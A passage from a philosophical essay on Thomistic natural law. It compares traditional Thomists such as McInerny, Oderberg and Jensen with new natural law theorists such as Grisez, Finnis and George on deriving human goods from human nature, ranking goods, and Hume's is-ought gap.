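These writers disagree about whether anyone needs to go through such an argument. McInerny makes the smallest claim. He agrees with Grisez that the first precepts are underived, but says that people seek things as what will complete or perfect them, so the precept to pursue good directs them to their own completion. The other precepts name parts of that completion, such as staying alive or knowing the truth, rather than means to some further end.

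McInerny therefore says that the precept to pursue knowledge is founded on the truth that "knowledge is good for man." He thinks Grisez and Finnis often treat this as a metaphysical truth that has nothing to do with practical judgments. He has to explain his own position further, because a precept founded on another truth sounds very much like one derived from it.

Jensen's lecture argues that a truth can be self-evident in Aquinas's sense and still depend on earlier knowledge. In its example, Suzie can't say what makes a good hygrometer because she has never heard of one. When Tony tells her that it measures the humidity in the air, she replies at once that a good one will measure humidity well. She needed Tony's fact, but she did not reason through a syllogism. On Jensen's view, people learn of human goods in the same way. The six steps would then be a philosopher's reconstruction of something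 that people see all at once.

This is a good account of how self-evidence and dependence can go together, and it fits Aquinas's own example that an angel's lack of a place is evident only to those who know it has no body. However, the hygrometer is an easier case than human nature. Somebody built it to measure humidity, and Tony simply reports this, but nobody is in a position to tell a child in the same way what human beings are for.

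Stephen Brock's *The Light That Binds* (2020) is further from deriving goods directly from human nature. According to Thomistica's review, *That Binding Yet Kindly Light*, Brock holds that reason grasps the good without first learning what people's inclinations are. He reads the inclinations Aquinas has in mind as those of a rational being, and holds that they follow from that grasp. On this point he is closer to Grisez than to Jensen.

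But Brock thinks that grasping the good already includes knowing something about oneself. Following a passage in Aquinas, he says that the intellect first apprehends something that exists, then itself understanding it, and then itself desiring it. A person gets the idea of good by seeing that truth is a desirable perfection of the mind. So some awareness of human nature, though perhaps vague, comes before any practical knowledge of human goods.

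Anthony Lisska's *Aquinas's Theory of Natural Law* (1996) is the encyclopedia's example of derivationism. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a theory of this type, which treats human beings as a natural kind, like gold or water, whose members share certain dispositional properties. A dispositional property is a readiness to behave or develop in some way, such as the brittleness of glass. In this theory, human dispositional properties fall into living, sensitive and rational groups, which match the three ranks in Aquinas's article, and happiness consists in actualizing them. The reviewer prefers "dispositional property" to "inclination" as a translation of Aquinas's Latin, partly to keep readers from thinking of Freudian urges.

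Oderberg begins with the order of the world as a whole. He imagines a world where gold turns into copper at random and nuggets fly off into orbit around Mars. Nobody there could learn to be thrifty or honest about money, so morality needs an orderly world. He also argues that this order is probably necessary, that it requires a lawgiver, and that human beings could hardly have a real essence if other things had none.

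His imaginary world supports only a small part of this. As he recognizes, moralists of all kinds might agree that people need a predictable world to act in. The claims about necessity and a lawgiver need separate arguments, which his opponents will dispute.

Oderberg's remarks about inclination bear more directly on Grisez. Oderberg agrees that people learn about goods through their inclinations, but says this must be "knowledge of nature through inclination". A man who feels drawn to company learns something about what sort of creature he is, and he can use that knowledge to judge whether to trust the attraction. Oderberg thinks that without such knowledge people could not tell true inclinations from false ones, or say what is good for anyone but themselves.

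### Is there an order among the goods?

McInerny believes that Aquinas's three ranks of inclination also order the goods, with the goods of reason at the top. He says that Aquinas and Aristotle both considered contemplation the highest activity, though neither thought that anyone could only contemplate.

Finnis denies that the basic goods have an objective hierarchy. In a passage that McInerny quotes, he says that they are all equally evident, that none is merely an aspect of another or a means to it, and that each can reasonably seem the most important to someone who focuses on it. Nothing matters more than life to a woman in a sinking boat, while a physicist close to a result may focus on knowledge and forget to eat. People can still set their own priorities, so a scholar may organize her life around knowledge and a surgeon his around health.

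Finnis has a moral reason for holding this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he argues in his 1980 book that nobody may ever set out to destroy a basic good in any of its instances, such as a particular person's life. Killing a patient to make a discovery would make sense only if the discovery were worth more than the patient's life, and Finnis holds that no instance of a basic good is worth more than, less than or the same as an instance of another. If knowledge ranked above life, a researcher would seem to have an argument for killing the patient.

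McInerny replies that the danger arises only if ranking one good below another makes the lower good a mere instrument. A good can serve a higher end and still be worth having for itself. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Finnis, because the researcher could agree that the patient's life is valuable in itself and still say that the discovery is more valuable. McInerny needs another reason why the killing is wrong. Aquinas has one, since he holds that a bad intention can make an act wrong no matter how much good comes of it. A Thomist can therefore keep both the ranking and the prohibition on the killing, but can't use Finnis's argument for the prohibition.

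Traditional Thomists have their own practical reasons for wanting to rank goods. Aquinas thinks it is unreasonable to pursue a greater good for the sake of a lesser one, for example by seeking friendship with God merely to stay alive. This criticism only makes sense if one good is greater than the other. According to Charlton, Jensen also objects that Grisez and Finnis give people an indefinite number of things to pursue and no order of priority among them.

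Oderberg argues that people can meaningfully pursue other goods only if life is itself worth pursuing. He is responding to an argument about euthanasia, which holds that life is good only while it allows a person to pursue other goods, and so stops being good for someone in an irreversible coma. He thinks that establishing his own view takes metaphysics, and that reflecting on one's own inclinations could never be enough. His premise is open to doubt, because a necessary condition of something good need not be good in itself. For example, people have to be awake to enjoy a conversation, but few of them value being awake for its own sake. Grisez and his colleagues also hold that life is good in itself, and they defend this without Oderberg's metaphysics.

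A study of human nature also might not produce a ranking of goods. Jensen imagines an alien who examines a car and finds that it can move, honk, warm the air and keep off the rain. The alien could list these as four goods of the car without realizing that the last three serve transportation. Similarly, someone who studied human powers one at a time would get an unranked list of goods, much like Finnis's.

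To rank human goods, a person would have to know what the whole human being is for. Aristotle argued that the human function must be whatever human beings alone can do, namely reason. Jensen calls this argument inadequate, because it assumes that human beings have a single function, and uniqueness is at best a sign of what that function is. He suggests instead that young people realize they did not cause themselves, and then think of themselves as parts of something larger, with a function in it, as a wheel has in a car. In this way, he says, they begin to see that they are moving toward God. Many people who agree that they didn't cause themselves will not conclude that they have a function. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly criticizes his book for jumping from philosophy to theology when it makes God the ultimate end.

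The traditional Thomists disagree about the order of goods. McInerny treats the moral virtues as preparing people for contemplation. Coyle (2017), in *Natural Law and Goodness in Thomistic Ethics*, ranks virtuous goods such as friendship, charity and justice above natural goods such as health and knowledge, which he says help people to live virtuously. He accuses Finnis of reversing this order by treating the virtues as ways of pursuing life, knowledge and other natural goods. McInerny and Coyle are both interpreting Aquinas, yet McInerny places knowledge near the top while Coyle counts it among the aids to virtue. They may partly differ because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind, but their disagreement suggests that the account of human nature they share does not settle the order by itself.

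### Knowing the goods without metaphysics

Few people could follow a derivation like the one for knowledge, yet Aquinas thinks that everyone knows the most basic precepts.

All the recent defenders reply by requiring less of ordinary people. Oderberg says that people need only some appreciation, "however attenuated", of the place their inclinations have in human life, and that the full theory is for justifying moral claims. Brock allows a common-sense grasp of good and evil that requires no philosophy, and in Jensen's example, Suzie needs to hear only one sentence about hygrometers. Jensen also thinks that untrained people can work out parts of the order among goods, such as that eating is for staying alive, and that emotions need guidance from reason because reason can compare options.

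These replies answer the objection for knowledge of the simpler goods. A girl who notices that she keeps trying to figure things out, and that some of her guesses turn out wrong, knows something about her own mind without any metaphysics. But the replies also bring the traditional Thomists much closer to Finnis, who holds that a person must have felt curiosity and found that questions have answers before she can see that knowledge is good. Both sides could accept this description of the girl. They would disagree about whether her awareness of how her mind works is part of her reason for thinking that knowledge is good or only the experience that led her to see it, and it would be hard to settle this by asking her.

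### Which exercise of a power completes it?

People can use their powers in many ways, and only some of these uses count as completing the person. Hands can play the piano or strangle someone. A mind can understand a proof or invent a convincing lie, and the lie may take more skill. According to the encyclopedia, derivationists have to explain how we know which uses fulfill a power. If we choose the proof because understanding is better than deceiving, we already knew what was good and learned nothing new from studying human nature.

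Jensen would answer by looking at what the power itself is directed toward. This works fairly well for the intellect. A liar has to know the truth to avoid telling it by accident, and he wants other people to believe his lie is true. Deception therefore depends on minds that are directed toward truth, while understanding doesn't require anyone to be directed toward error. This gives a reason to treat truth as the end of the intellect without first assuming that truth is good.

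Other goods are harder to derive from human nature. Oderberg says that real aesthetic experience fulfills human nature and ugliness perverts it. But people use the same eyes and hands to make and enjoy ugly things as beautiful ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which activity fulfills them without first judging that beauty is better. The dispute about sexuality raises the same difficulty. Jensen infers the purpose of sex from the reproductive organs, whereas Finnis stresses that Aquinas saw marriage as a form of friendship, and we can't tell from the organs which fact about human beings is more important.

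The encyclopedia suggests using both methods. People's direct grasp of some goods could help supply the bridge principles that connect human nature with human good, and studying human nature could then correct what they think they grasp. A couple who already see that friendship is good would have a reason to consider more than the sexual organs when they ask what sex is for. Using both methods would make the circularity less damaging, but only for a Thomist who accepts that people can know some goods before deriving any.

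## Whether statements of fact can yield statements of what ought to be done

Traditional Thomists hold that understanding completes the human mind. A student could accept this and still ask why she should study tonight. New natural law theorists think that no further facts about the mind would answer her, because facts alone never imply what she ought to do. Their critics reply that this worry comes from modern philosophy and that Aquinas did not share it.

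### Hume's law and Moore's fallacy

Doubt that they can goes back to a passage in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, which Grant quotes. Hume says that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or by describing human affairs, and then suddenly write "ought" where they had been writing "is". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he thinks they should give a reason for it, and he finds it inconceivable that they could deduce it from statements about what is. Later philosophers turned his complaint into a rule, now called Hume's law, that premises that only state what is the case never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done.

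Moore's naturalistic fallacy is the error of defining "good" as some natural property, such as pleasure or whatever helps a species survive. This is different from breaching Hume's law, but as Grant notes, most recent writers use Moore's phrase for that breach, which makes the debate harder to follow.

Moore was concerned with what "good" means, and Hume with whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If "good" means "pleasant" and sunbathing is pleasant, it validly follows that sunbathing is good, so Moore would have to attack the definition. Someone who argues that people ought to sunbathe because it is pleasant has not defined anything, but Hume would ask how the "ought" follows. Traditional Thomists have to answer both men, because they define the good as completion and also infer what people ought to pursue from what is good for them.

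### The argument of 1987

Grisez had already used a version of Hume's law against the textbook reading in 1965. Grisez and colleagues state it more carefully in their 1987 paper, and say that it separates their theory from the classical ones, at least as many people have understood those. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A principle and the conclusions people draw from it are propositions, and the relation between them is a logical one.
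2. Sound reasoning does not introduce anything that is missing from its premises.
3. Theoretical truths state what is, while practical truths state what "is to be".
4. No set of theoretical premises therefore yields a practical truth.
5. The first principles of action and morality therefore cannot be truths of metaphysics or of the philosophy of human nature.

The third premise rests on Grisez's contrast between knowledge that conforms to the facts and knowledge that people act on to bring something about. When a cook judges that there is to be soup for supper, there is no soup yet for the judgment to match. Grisez and his co-authors therefore say that a practical proposition is true by anticipating what people can bring about by acting on it, and by directing them toward it. They expect the objection that truth always means matching reality, and answer that "is to be" does not mean "is".

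The second premise should claim only that a conclusion cannot direct people to act unless something in the meaning of the premises already does. The broader claim that a conclusion cannot contain words the premises lack is false. "Tom is a bachelor" entails that Tom is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Even "ought" can appear for the first time in a valid conclusion. If it is raining, it follows that either it is raining or everyone ought to carry an umbrella. This example is consistent with the narrower claim, since the conclusion doesn't direct anyone to act.

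Grisez and his co-authors concede that some "is" statements entail "ought" statements, which fits this narrower claim. From "This is the act an honest person would do", they say, one can deduce that the act ought to be done. The premise has the grammar of a factual statement, but it describes something that embodies a moral norm. One therefore cannot tell which statements entail an "ought" by looking for the word "is".

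The paper gives this concession only two sentences, but it lets a traditional Thomist ask why "human" can't carry a norm if "honest" can. The third premise assumes that truths about human nature are more like reports of someone's weight than reports of someone's honesty, and the two sides disagree about that assumption. Oderberg therefore has some reason to say that the paper presupposes a division between facts and values. But its argument requires only a fairly modest division, because Grisez and his colleagues hold that practical principles are true and that the basic goods really do fulfill people.

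### Joe's diet and a bowl of cereal

McInerny had attacked the earlier version of the argument in 1980, mostly with examples. He suggests that if Grisez is right, it must be illicit to move from "Wheaties are good for you" (Wheaties are an American breakfast cereal) to "You ought to eat Wheaties". In another example, Joe weighs two hundred and fifty pounds, so he ought to go on a diet. A defender of Hume's law will say that this inference relies on an unstated premise, that being overweight is unhealthy, and that this premise is a value judgment. McInerny asks whether it is one. If Joe answered "Who wants to be healthy?", we would find him odd, but McInerny doubts that we would accuse anyone of a fallacy. He says the concern to avoid such inferences may be a sign of "over-fastidiousness", and elsewhere that it has a dated charm.

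In support he quotes two statements from Philip Devine's *The Ethics of Homicide*, that tuberculosis is a disease and that a child ought to be able to talk before the age of five. They fit neither side of the divide between "is" and "ought". Both seem to be things a doctor could simply know, yet neither is neutral in the way a blood pressure reading is.

McInerny's example of Joe, whose weight is meant to show that he ought to diet, is a weaker objection to Hume's law than McInerny intends. Once McInerny adds the premise about health, the conclusion no longer rests on Joe's weight alone, so the force of the example depends on what that premise contains. Grant argues that the conclusion does not follow even with this premise, and that what is missing depends on the kind of "ought" McInerny wants to derive.

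Some "oughts" are conditional on a desire. In Grant's example, a teenager wants to take his girlfriend to the prom in a limousine, and his father tells him that he ought to start saving his allowance. If the boy stops wanting the limousine, the advice no longer applies. Joe's diet works the same way if we add the premise that Joe wants to be healthy, since all the premises are then factual and the conclusion follows. A categorical "ought" applies to people whatever they want. To reach one, McInerny needs a categorical premise, such as "One ought to pursue one's health".

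Grant points out that when several means would serve the same end, the most one can say is that a person ought to use one of them. Wheaties can be good for your health without being necessary for it, since porridge might do as well, so a healthy eater who never eats Wheaties is not neglecting anything.

Grant is right that facts can entail conditional "oughts", but this does little to answer Hume. In this sense, a man who wants to poison his rival ought to buy arsenic, whether or not he should poison him. Grant sees more promise in a theory based on the desire for happiness, because every human being has that desire by nature and the resulting precepts could hold for everyone. But such a theory would have difficulty ruling out injustice. Grant imagines a doctor who is curious about how certain toxins affect the immune system and could test them on patients without being caught. If all "oughts"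 depend on the doctor's desire for happiness, a defender of the theory has to show that harming the patients would make the doctor less happy, and Grant thinks that would be hard to do without appealing to revelation.

For Grisez and his co-authors, Joe's desire also can't explain how people first come to know that health is good, because people can rationally want health only once they understand it as something to pursue. Grisez later repeated a warning from his 1965 article against the illusion that practical knowledge is just theoretical knowledge with force of will added.

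Devine's examples are harder to dismiss, because "disease" both describes a condition and marks it as a defect. They show that describing and evaluating are not sharply separate. But a person can evaluate something without having any reason to act. A mechanic may judge that a bank robber's getaway car is in excellent condition and still hope that it breaks down. Similarly, someone who says that a five-year-old ought to be able to talk is comparing the child with a standard, not telling the child to do anything. The comparison gives the parents a reason to call a doctor only because the child's speech matters.

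### Veatch and the "ought" inside human nature

Henry Veatch went further than McInerny. In an article and a book review, both from 1981, he argued that Finnis and Grisez had cut ethics off from the facts of human nature. Schultz (1985), in *Is-Ought*, reports that Veatch called this a "canker" on Finnis's otherwise excellent book and thought that separating nature from morals would help people who regard ethics as mere convention. Veatch asked how natural law ethics could be anything but an attempt to base morals on nature. According to Grant, he attributed Finnis and Grisez's scruples about "is" and "ought" to "Oxbridge superstitions".

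Veatch thinks that people who accept Hume's law imagine a nature as something like a geometrical figure. A triangle has all its properties at once and is not becoming anything, so any "ought" would have to come from outside it. But Veatch holds that nobody can say what human beings are without mentioning what they have the potential to become, and he identifies this end with what they ought to be. On his view, nobody has to infer an "ought" from the "is" of human nature, which "already has its 'ought' contained within it". Anthony Lisska's dispositional account of human nature follows the same strategy.

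Veatch's argument at least has the right form by the standard of the 1987 concession, because he claims that human nature embodies a norm, as honesty does. But this norm seems to be like the one in Devine's remark about the child. An oak seedling trapped under a pavement falls short of what an oak ought to be, but nobody therefore has a duty to dig up the pavement. Veatch adds that it is "incumbent" on people to try to become what their nature points to. Grant observes that this word suggests a categorical "ought", and judges that neither Veatch nor Lisska has shown how to deduce one from descriptive premises.

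Human beings, like seedlings, have an unfinished nature, but they also decide what to do, which is an important difference. It would be strange for the student to understand that studying would complete her and feel no interest in it, and this counts in Veatch's favor. But she would make no logical mistake if she said, "I see that it would complete me, but why should I want to be complete?", and repeating the description of her nature would not answer her question.

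### How Finnis and Grisez replied

Finnis and Grisez answered McInerny in 1981. According to Schultz, they do not defend the position that McInerny and Veatch were attacking. They affirm that everything in nature, including human nature, is directed toward ends, and they accept that metaphysical truths are an essential part of how people reach normative conclusions. But they deny that theoretical and practical principles are of the same kind, because working out what is the case and directing action are different uses of reason.

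They would therefore accept the argument about Joe. His weight and the medical facts are theoretical premises, and the principle that health is to be pursued is a practical one. Together, these premises support the conclusion that he ought to diet, provided nothing more important stands in the way. They also repeat a point from Grisez's 1965 article, that one can go directly from "this act is virtuous" to "this act ought to be done", so the 1987 paper's treatment of honesty was not a late retreat under pressure from critics.

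Finnis (1982) replied separately to Veatch in *Natural Law and the "Is"-"Ought" Question*. He invited Veatch to look again at his own earlier work, which he thought raised serious questions for Veatch's reading of Aristotle and Aquinas. In one of several passages Schultz quotes, Finnis writes that the basic goods are good for human beings "with the nature they have". He rejects the idea that ethical principles have no basis in fact or nature. He disagrees with Veatch because he thinks people's primary grasp of the human good is practical.

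This refutes the charge that Finnis and Grisez make morality a matter of convention, but it does less to explain what their first principles are. Schultz asks what sort of "ought" these principles contain, since Finnis and Grisez treat "knowledge is to be pursued" as a statement of what ought to be done. This "ought" doesn't depend on anyone's desires, and it isn't moral, since they say that bad people act on the same principles as good people. Grisez once calls it the "ought" of common sense, which Schultz finds unenlightening. She adds that, in his view, people can reject any of these principles in practice except the first, and asks what kind of "ought" a person is free to reject.

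These principles seem best understood as giving reasons without deciding which reason should prevail. Suppose a man is reading in a library when his brother telephones from a hospital. The principle that knowledge is to be pursued gives him a reason to go on reading, but he should still leave. For Finnis and Grisez, a morally right choice respects all the basic goods, including those the person isn't then acting for. Getting from facts to moral duties therefore takes two steps, from facts to reasons and from reasons to duties, and the word "ought" obscures the difference between them. McInerny says that Aquinas grouped the first principles with moral precepts, but McInerny considers this a matter of terminology. He even suggests that precepts directing people to ends may be less properly moral than precepts about means, and that Finnis and Grisez may have meant the same thing.

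### Is "knowledge is good for man" a fact or a directive?

McInerny's real test case is whether "Knowledge is good for man" entails "Men ought to pursue knowledge", and he thinks it does. He also thinks Grisez's worries about Hume could undercut both Grisez's own procedure and Aquinas's. He doubts that grammar can separate practical statements from theoretical ones. One of Aquinas's three criteria for practical thinking is whether its object is something people can make or do. By that criterion, even a plain description of a house is slightly practical, because people build houses.

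The sentence "knowledge is good for human beings" has more than one use. A biologist from another planet could write it in her notebook without caring whether humans have any knowledge. When a human being says it while deciding whether to go back to school, it expresses a reason to go. Grisez and Finnis are right that the biologist's statement doesn't direct anyone to act. But McInerny is also right that people normally use the sentence in the second way, and that calling it a metaphysical truth with no bearing on action sounds artificial.

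Schultz thinks the sentence is descriptive in both uses. She notes that Finnis himself calls "Knowledge is a good to be pursued" a correct judgment about a form of human well-being, which is how one talks about a description. On her view, a statement of what ought to be done is basically descriptive, and when people use it to direct someone, the description justifies the direction. Schultz-Aldrich (2003), in *Revisiting Aquinas on "Naturalism"*, argues that even if practical reason knew the human goods immediately, which she denies, it would still know them through a description, because otherwise moral judgments could not be objective.

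One reason to agree with her is that people can reason with such sentences without directing anybody. Someone with no opinion about whether knowledge is good for people can still sensibly say, "If knowledge is good for people, then libraries are worth paying for." A command can't replace the "if" clause, since "if pursue knowledge, then libraries are worth paying for" is ungrammatical. This would be a serious objection to Grisez if he thought the precepts were commands, but he distinguishes "is to be pursued" from the imperative "pursue!", and "if knowledge is to be pursued" is grammatical.

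The disagreement between Schultz and Grisez is therefore smaller than it appears. Both think the principle about knowledge is true and can guide action. Schultz calls it a description of what ought to be, while Grisez uses "description" only for statements of what already is. Schultz's usage makes it easier to see how moral judgments can be objective, but it does not by itself help anyone derive one. If "ought" statements are also descriptions, Hume's question becomes how to derive descriptions that contain an "ought" from descriptions that don't.

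### What a bridge principle achieves

The obvious remedy is to add a bridge principle. With one in place, the derivation for knowledge becomes valid:

1. Whatever completes a human being is to be pursued.
2. Knowledge completes human beings.
3. Knowledge is therefore to be pursued.

Hume's law does not refute this argument, because its first premise, that what completes us is to be pursued, is already practical. In a sense this only moves the problem, since we must now explain how we know that premise, and we can't infer it from more facts without another practical premise. Anyone who starts from facts about what people are or do needs a premise of this sort to conclude what ought to be done, and so would a machine that had only records of human behavior.

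Although the bridge only moves the gap, it helps traditional Thomists, because they then need only one practical principle and can get the rest from the study of human nature. Otherwise they would have to derive a directive from facts separately for knowledge, health, friendship and every other good on the list. Both sides already accept that at least one principle needs no proof, namely that good is to be done and pursued. If Hume's law is the only objection, traditional Thomists can use that principle as the bridge and derive the other precepts from it. Grant reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that nobody can deduce a categorical "ought" from facts alone, but denies that this prevents people from inferring the content of natural law from a prior account of human nature.

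The 1987 argument is therefore sound on the narrower reading of its second premise, but it shows only that at least one practical principle must be underived. The new natural law theorists need more than this, because they believe each basic good has its own underived principle, and they cannot establish by logic alone whether there are seven such principles or one.

However, an argument that uses Aquinas's first precept to move from fact to obligation is valid only if "good" means the same thing throughout. Jensen defines the good as completion, while Grisez takes the word in the first precept to mean an end that someone sees as worth acting for. If the precept uses Grisez's sense and the premise about knowledge uses Jensen's, the argument equivocates. To avoid this, the traditional Thomist has to say that what completes a human being and what is worth pursuing are the same thing. Moore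 attacked this kind of identification, so the Thomist still has to answer his objection after meeting Hume's.

A Thomist could defend the identification by pointing out that it fits cases such as health, knowledge and friendship, which all seem both to complete people and to be worth pursuing. But this defense uses judgments about particular goods to support the general principle, so it can't also use the principle to establish those judgments. Grisez and his colleagues think that people start from the particular goods. They agree that the basic goods give people reasons to act because these goods are aspects of human fulfillment, but they offer this to explain why the goods motivate people. They say explicitly that they are not trying to deduce the first principles from it, and that nobody can.

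## Whether goods can depend on human nature without being learned from it

Grisez and his colleagues say that the basic goods are aspects of human fulfillment. If they are right, it seems odd that human nature could make friendship good and yet provide no premise from which we could infer that it is good. New natural law theorists answer by distinguishing two ways in which goods might depend on human nature.

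### Being and knowledge

People chewed willow bark for pain for centuries before chemists found out what in the bark relieved it. The relief depended on the bark's chemistry, which philosophers would call dependence in being, but people knew about the relief without knowing any chemistry.

Human goods depend on human nature if they are good because people have the nature they have. Knowledge of those goods depends on human nature if people must learn what is good from an account of that nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought that our common human nature makes the human good what it is. Grant points out that someone can agree with this and still deny that people must learn what is good from an account of human nature, because we can know a thing before we know what it depends on.

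Robert George takes this position in a 1992 essay, *Natural Law and Human Nature*, where he answers McInerny and others who say that Finnis has cut morality off from human nature. George says that knowledge of the basic goods "need not, and logically cannot, be deduced" from facts about human nature (quoted in *The Complexities of Natural Law*, a First Things review of the collection containing the essay). He adds that the goods are still grounded in that nature. In *Natural Law God and Human Rights*, George (2010) uses the same idea to explain why there are several basic goods. He says that human nature is determinate but complex. People are rational animals, so their good includes both bodily and intellectual well-being, and friendship is part of their flourishing as individuals.

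Finnis had already said much the same. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* he reads Aquinas as holding that people experience their nature from the inside, in their inclinations, before they study it from the outside. In *Fundamentals of Ethics* (1983) he supports this with a rule he finds in Aristotle and Aquinas, that we understand a thing's nature through its capacities, its capacities through their exercise, and their exercise through its objects. The objects of human action are goods such as knowledge and friendship, so no one can fully understand human nature without grasping these goods.

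Finnis still held this view in his 1998 book on Aquinas. Paterson's *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism* quotes him as writing that "the epistemic relationship is the reverse" of the one traditional Thomists describe. He says that any deep understanding of human nature comes partly from practical knowledge of the goods. This is plausible, because a researcher who had never seen the point of friendship could record how often people meet and what they give one another, but would not understand what they were doing.

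However, Finnis is talking about a deep understanding of human nature, while traditional Thomists such as Oderberg and Brock claim only that people must be vaguely aware of human nature before they can grasp the goods. Both claims could be true. A girl might need a rough idea of her own mind to see that knowledge is good, and need to see that before she can understand her mind well. According to Murray's dissertation on Grisez's moral theory, Finnis accepts part of this. He agrees that practical knowledge presupposes some knowledge that is not practical, though he thinks practical knowledge soon goes further.

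Some critics reject the distinction itself. Lisska, in *Is Ethical Naturalism Possible in Thomas Aquinas?*, thinks that George's use of it fails, and bases Aquinas's ethics on a metaphysics of natural kinds. Paterson objects that Aquinas recognized only one intellect, which becomes practical when it applies what it knows to action. He argues that if practical reason had its own source of knowledge, it would have to be a different power. But a single power can have several starting points. The same intellect learns algebra and French without inferring one from the other. Paterson is also arguing only about what Aquinas meant, and he himself agrees with Finnis that nobody can derive values from facts alone.

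### What a solitary species would value

Imagine a species of octopus as intelligent as humans. Each octopus hatches as its mother dies, drifts away from its siblings and lives alone, except when it mates. It can ask questions, make plans and choose what to do. Would friendship be good for it?

A Platonist could say that friendship is good in itself but beyond the octopus's reach. Both groups of Thomists tie goods to the creature's nature, so both can say that an octopus without friends may be missing nothing. Both would presumably also say that knowledge is good for it, since it has an intellect. They disagree about how anyone would find out what is good for it.

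On the traditional account, a human zoologist could examine the octopus's powers and work out what completes them. On Finnis's account, the octopuses would recognize their own goods by reflecting on what they do. The zoologist could recognize some of these goods too, such as knowledge, because she has wanted answers herself. But suppose the octopuses care about some activity that involves tasting with their arms, which humans cannot do. She could observe that they keep returning to it and never give a further reason. She might reasonably believe them when they said it was worthwhile, but she would be relying on their word.

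The example raises a difficulty for Finnis. Grisez and his colleagues say that a woman who understands why friendship is good sees that it is good for anybody, not just for her. "Anybody" should not include the octopus, but if her insight contains no thought about what human beings are, it is hard to see why it applies to her neighbor and not to the octopus. She must think that her neighbor is like her in some relevant way, which is a theoretical judgment about the two of them. Finnis could reply that she needs only a rough idea of people like herself. This seems right, but it also means that a little knowledge of human nature affects the content of her principle as well as when it occurs to her.

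Traditional Thomists have a different problem. Female octopuses typically stop eating while they guard their eggs, and then die. They develop this way when nothing interferes, so on Oderberg's account it belongs to their nature. Yet an intelligent octopus might well ask for food, and a human friend would have good reason to bring her some. A traditional Thomist can answer that this octopus is rational by nature, so reason should govern her instinct to starve. But that leaves open what reason should decide. To conclude that she should eat, we need to judge that her life is worth preserving now that others could look after the eggs, and we can't learn that from her anatomy.

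### Murphy's argument

Paterson reports a criticism from the theologian Jean Porter, who asks what sort of thing a basic good is. She thinks Finnis writes as though the goods were Platonic forms with an existence of their own. Gerard Bradley and George reply that the goods are intrinsic to human beings, irreducible, and grasped by practical reason. Paterson thinks this evades her question. Anyone who accepts that goods depend on human nature for their existence can give a better answer. Friendship is a condition that people can be in, and it is good because it completes creatures like them, so we don't need a separate entity called the good of friendship.

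But if goods are conditions of human beings, it becomes harder to explain why a study of human beings could not reveal them. Mark Murphy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, presses this point. He argues that anyone who thinks human nature grounds human goods will find it hard to rule out learning them from human nature. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Human nature grounds the human good.
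2. To say this is to say that human nature explains why certain things are good for human beings.
3. If facts about human nature explain why something is good, a person who knew those facts and understood the explanation could learn from them that it is good.
4. It is therefore possible, at least in principle, to learn what is good for human beings by studying human nature.

George's distinction is compatible with this argument. It shows that people can know the goods without first studying human nature, and Murphy claims only that they could also learn them by studying it. Similarly, people knew that willow bark relieved pain before chemists understood how its active compound worked, but once chemists understood this, they could predict that certain other compounds would relieve pain too.

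One might object that a fact can explain something without enabling anyone to know it. According to *The Complexities of Natural Law*, Jeremy Waldron makes a similar point elsewhere in the 1992 collection, in reply to Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who wants to ground morality in nature so that people can know it. Waldron replies that morality might be written in nature even if humans could not read it. The warning is fair, but Murphy can accept it because he does not say how much anyone would learn in practice.

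A more serious reply is that people know the explanatory link only through practical insight. Chemists could predict pain relief from their knowledge of enzymes only because people in pain had already told them which compounds helped. Similarly, a new natural law theorist can say that human nature explains why friendship is good, but that only someone who already sees some things as good can tell which facts about human nature explain this. Grant describes how a person might know that knowledge fulfills a natural human power and then see, without inferring it, that knowledge is something to pursue.

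This reply is correct but limited, since it still allows a good deal of derivation. Suppose a man has never heard music, but has learned from experience that using his other capacities, such as his curiosity and his skill with tools, is worthwhile for its own sake. If a doctor tells him that he has an unusually fine ear and memory for patterns of sound, he could reasonably conclude that music would probably be good for him. He relies on practical knowledge of other goods, but he has inferred this one from a fact about his nature.

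The new natural law theorist could block this inference by denying any general link between fulfilling human capacities and being good, so that each good needs its own insight. But then it would be unclear what it means to say that human nature explains the goods, since an explanation of why friendship is good ought to have some bearing on other cases. Accepting the inference seems better. George's claim that the goods cannot be derived from facts remains true of facts alone, and Murphy is right that people can derive some goods from human nature if they already know others. This does not prove the traditional Thomist case, because traditional Thomists think some knowledge of human nature comes before any knowledge of the goods.

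### Combining two points of view

Murphy calls the two ways of knowing the goods derivationism, which takes an observer's point of view, and inclinationism, which takes a participant's. The derivationist asks what potentialities human beings have and what would fulfill them. Murphy notes that a follower of Hobbes could also be a derivationist, by studying what people actually desire, adding a theory of how their desires arise, and concluding that every biologically sound human being must want certain things. This version doesn't need Aquinas's metaphysics, but it must assume that what people necessarily desire is good for them.

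The inclinationist starts from the point of view of someone already pursuing things. For example, a girl who keeps asking questions already treats answers as worth having. Murphy calls this an implicit grasp of the good, which the girl makes explicit when she reflects on what she has been doing.

Murphy would combine the two. He thinks that some goods are easier to recognize as an observer and others as a participant. For example, a doctor can see that a child who grows up without language is missing something, though the child may not notice. But someone who enjoys music may learn more about why it is worth hearing than someone who measures an audience's heartbeats. Since Murphy thinks that human goods depend closely on human nature, he expects a complete account of them to make sense from both points of view.

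Each point of view can also correct the other. A study of human nature might give a principled reason to leave power and prestige off the list of basic goods, even though people strongly pursue them. Knowing which good a natural function serves can in turn tell us how to treat that function. Theopolis Institute's *Basic Goods* (2014) describes an argument by Patrick Lee and George that acting against a natural function is not always wrong. An animal's power to nourish itself serves its health, but blocking that power may sometimes be in the animal's interest. For example, a vet may withhold food before surgery to protect the animal's health.

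This combination fits ordinary reasoning better than either method alone. To adopt it, traditional Thomists would have to accept that the study of human nature depends partly on goods that people already recognize. New natural law theorists would have to accept that such study can add to or shorten the list of basic goods, not just help people pursue the goods already on it.

### Hittinger's charge

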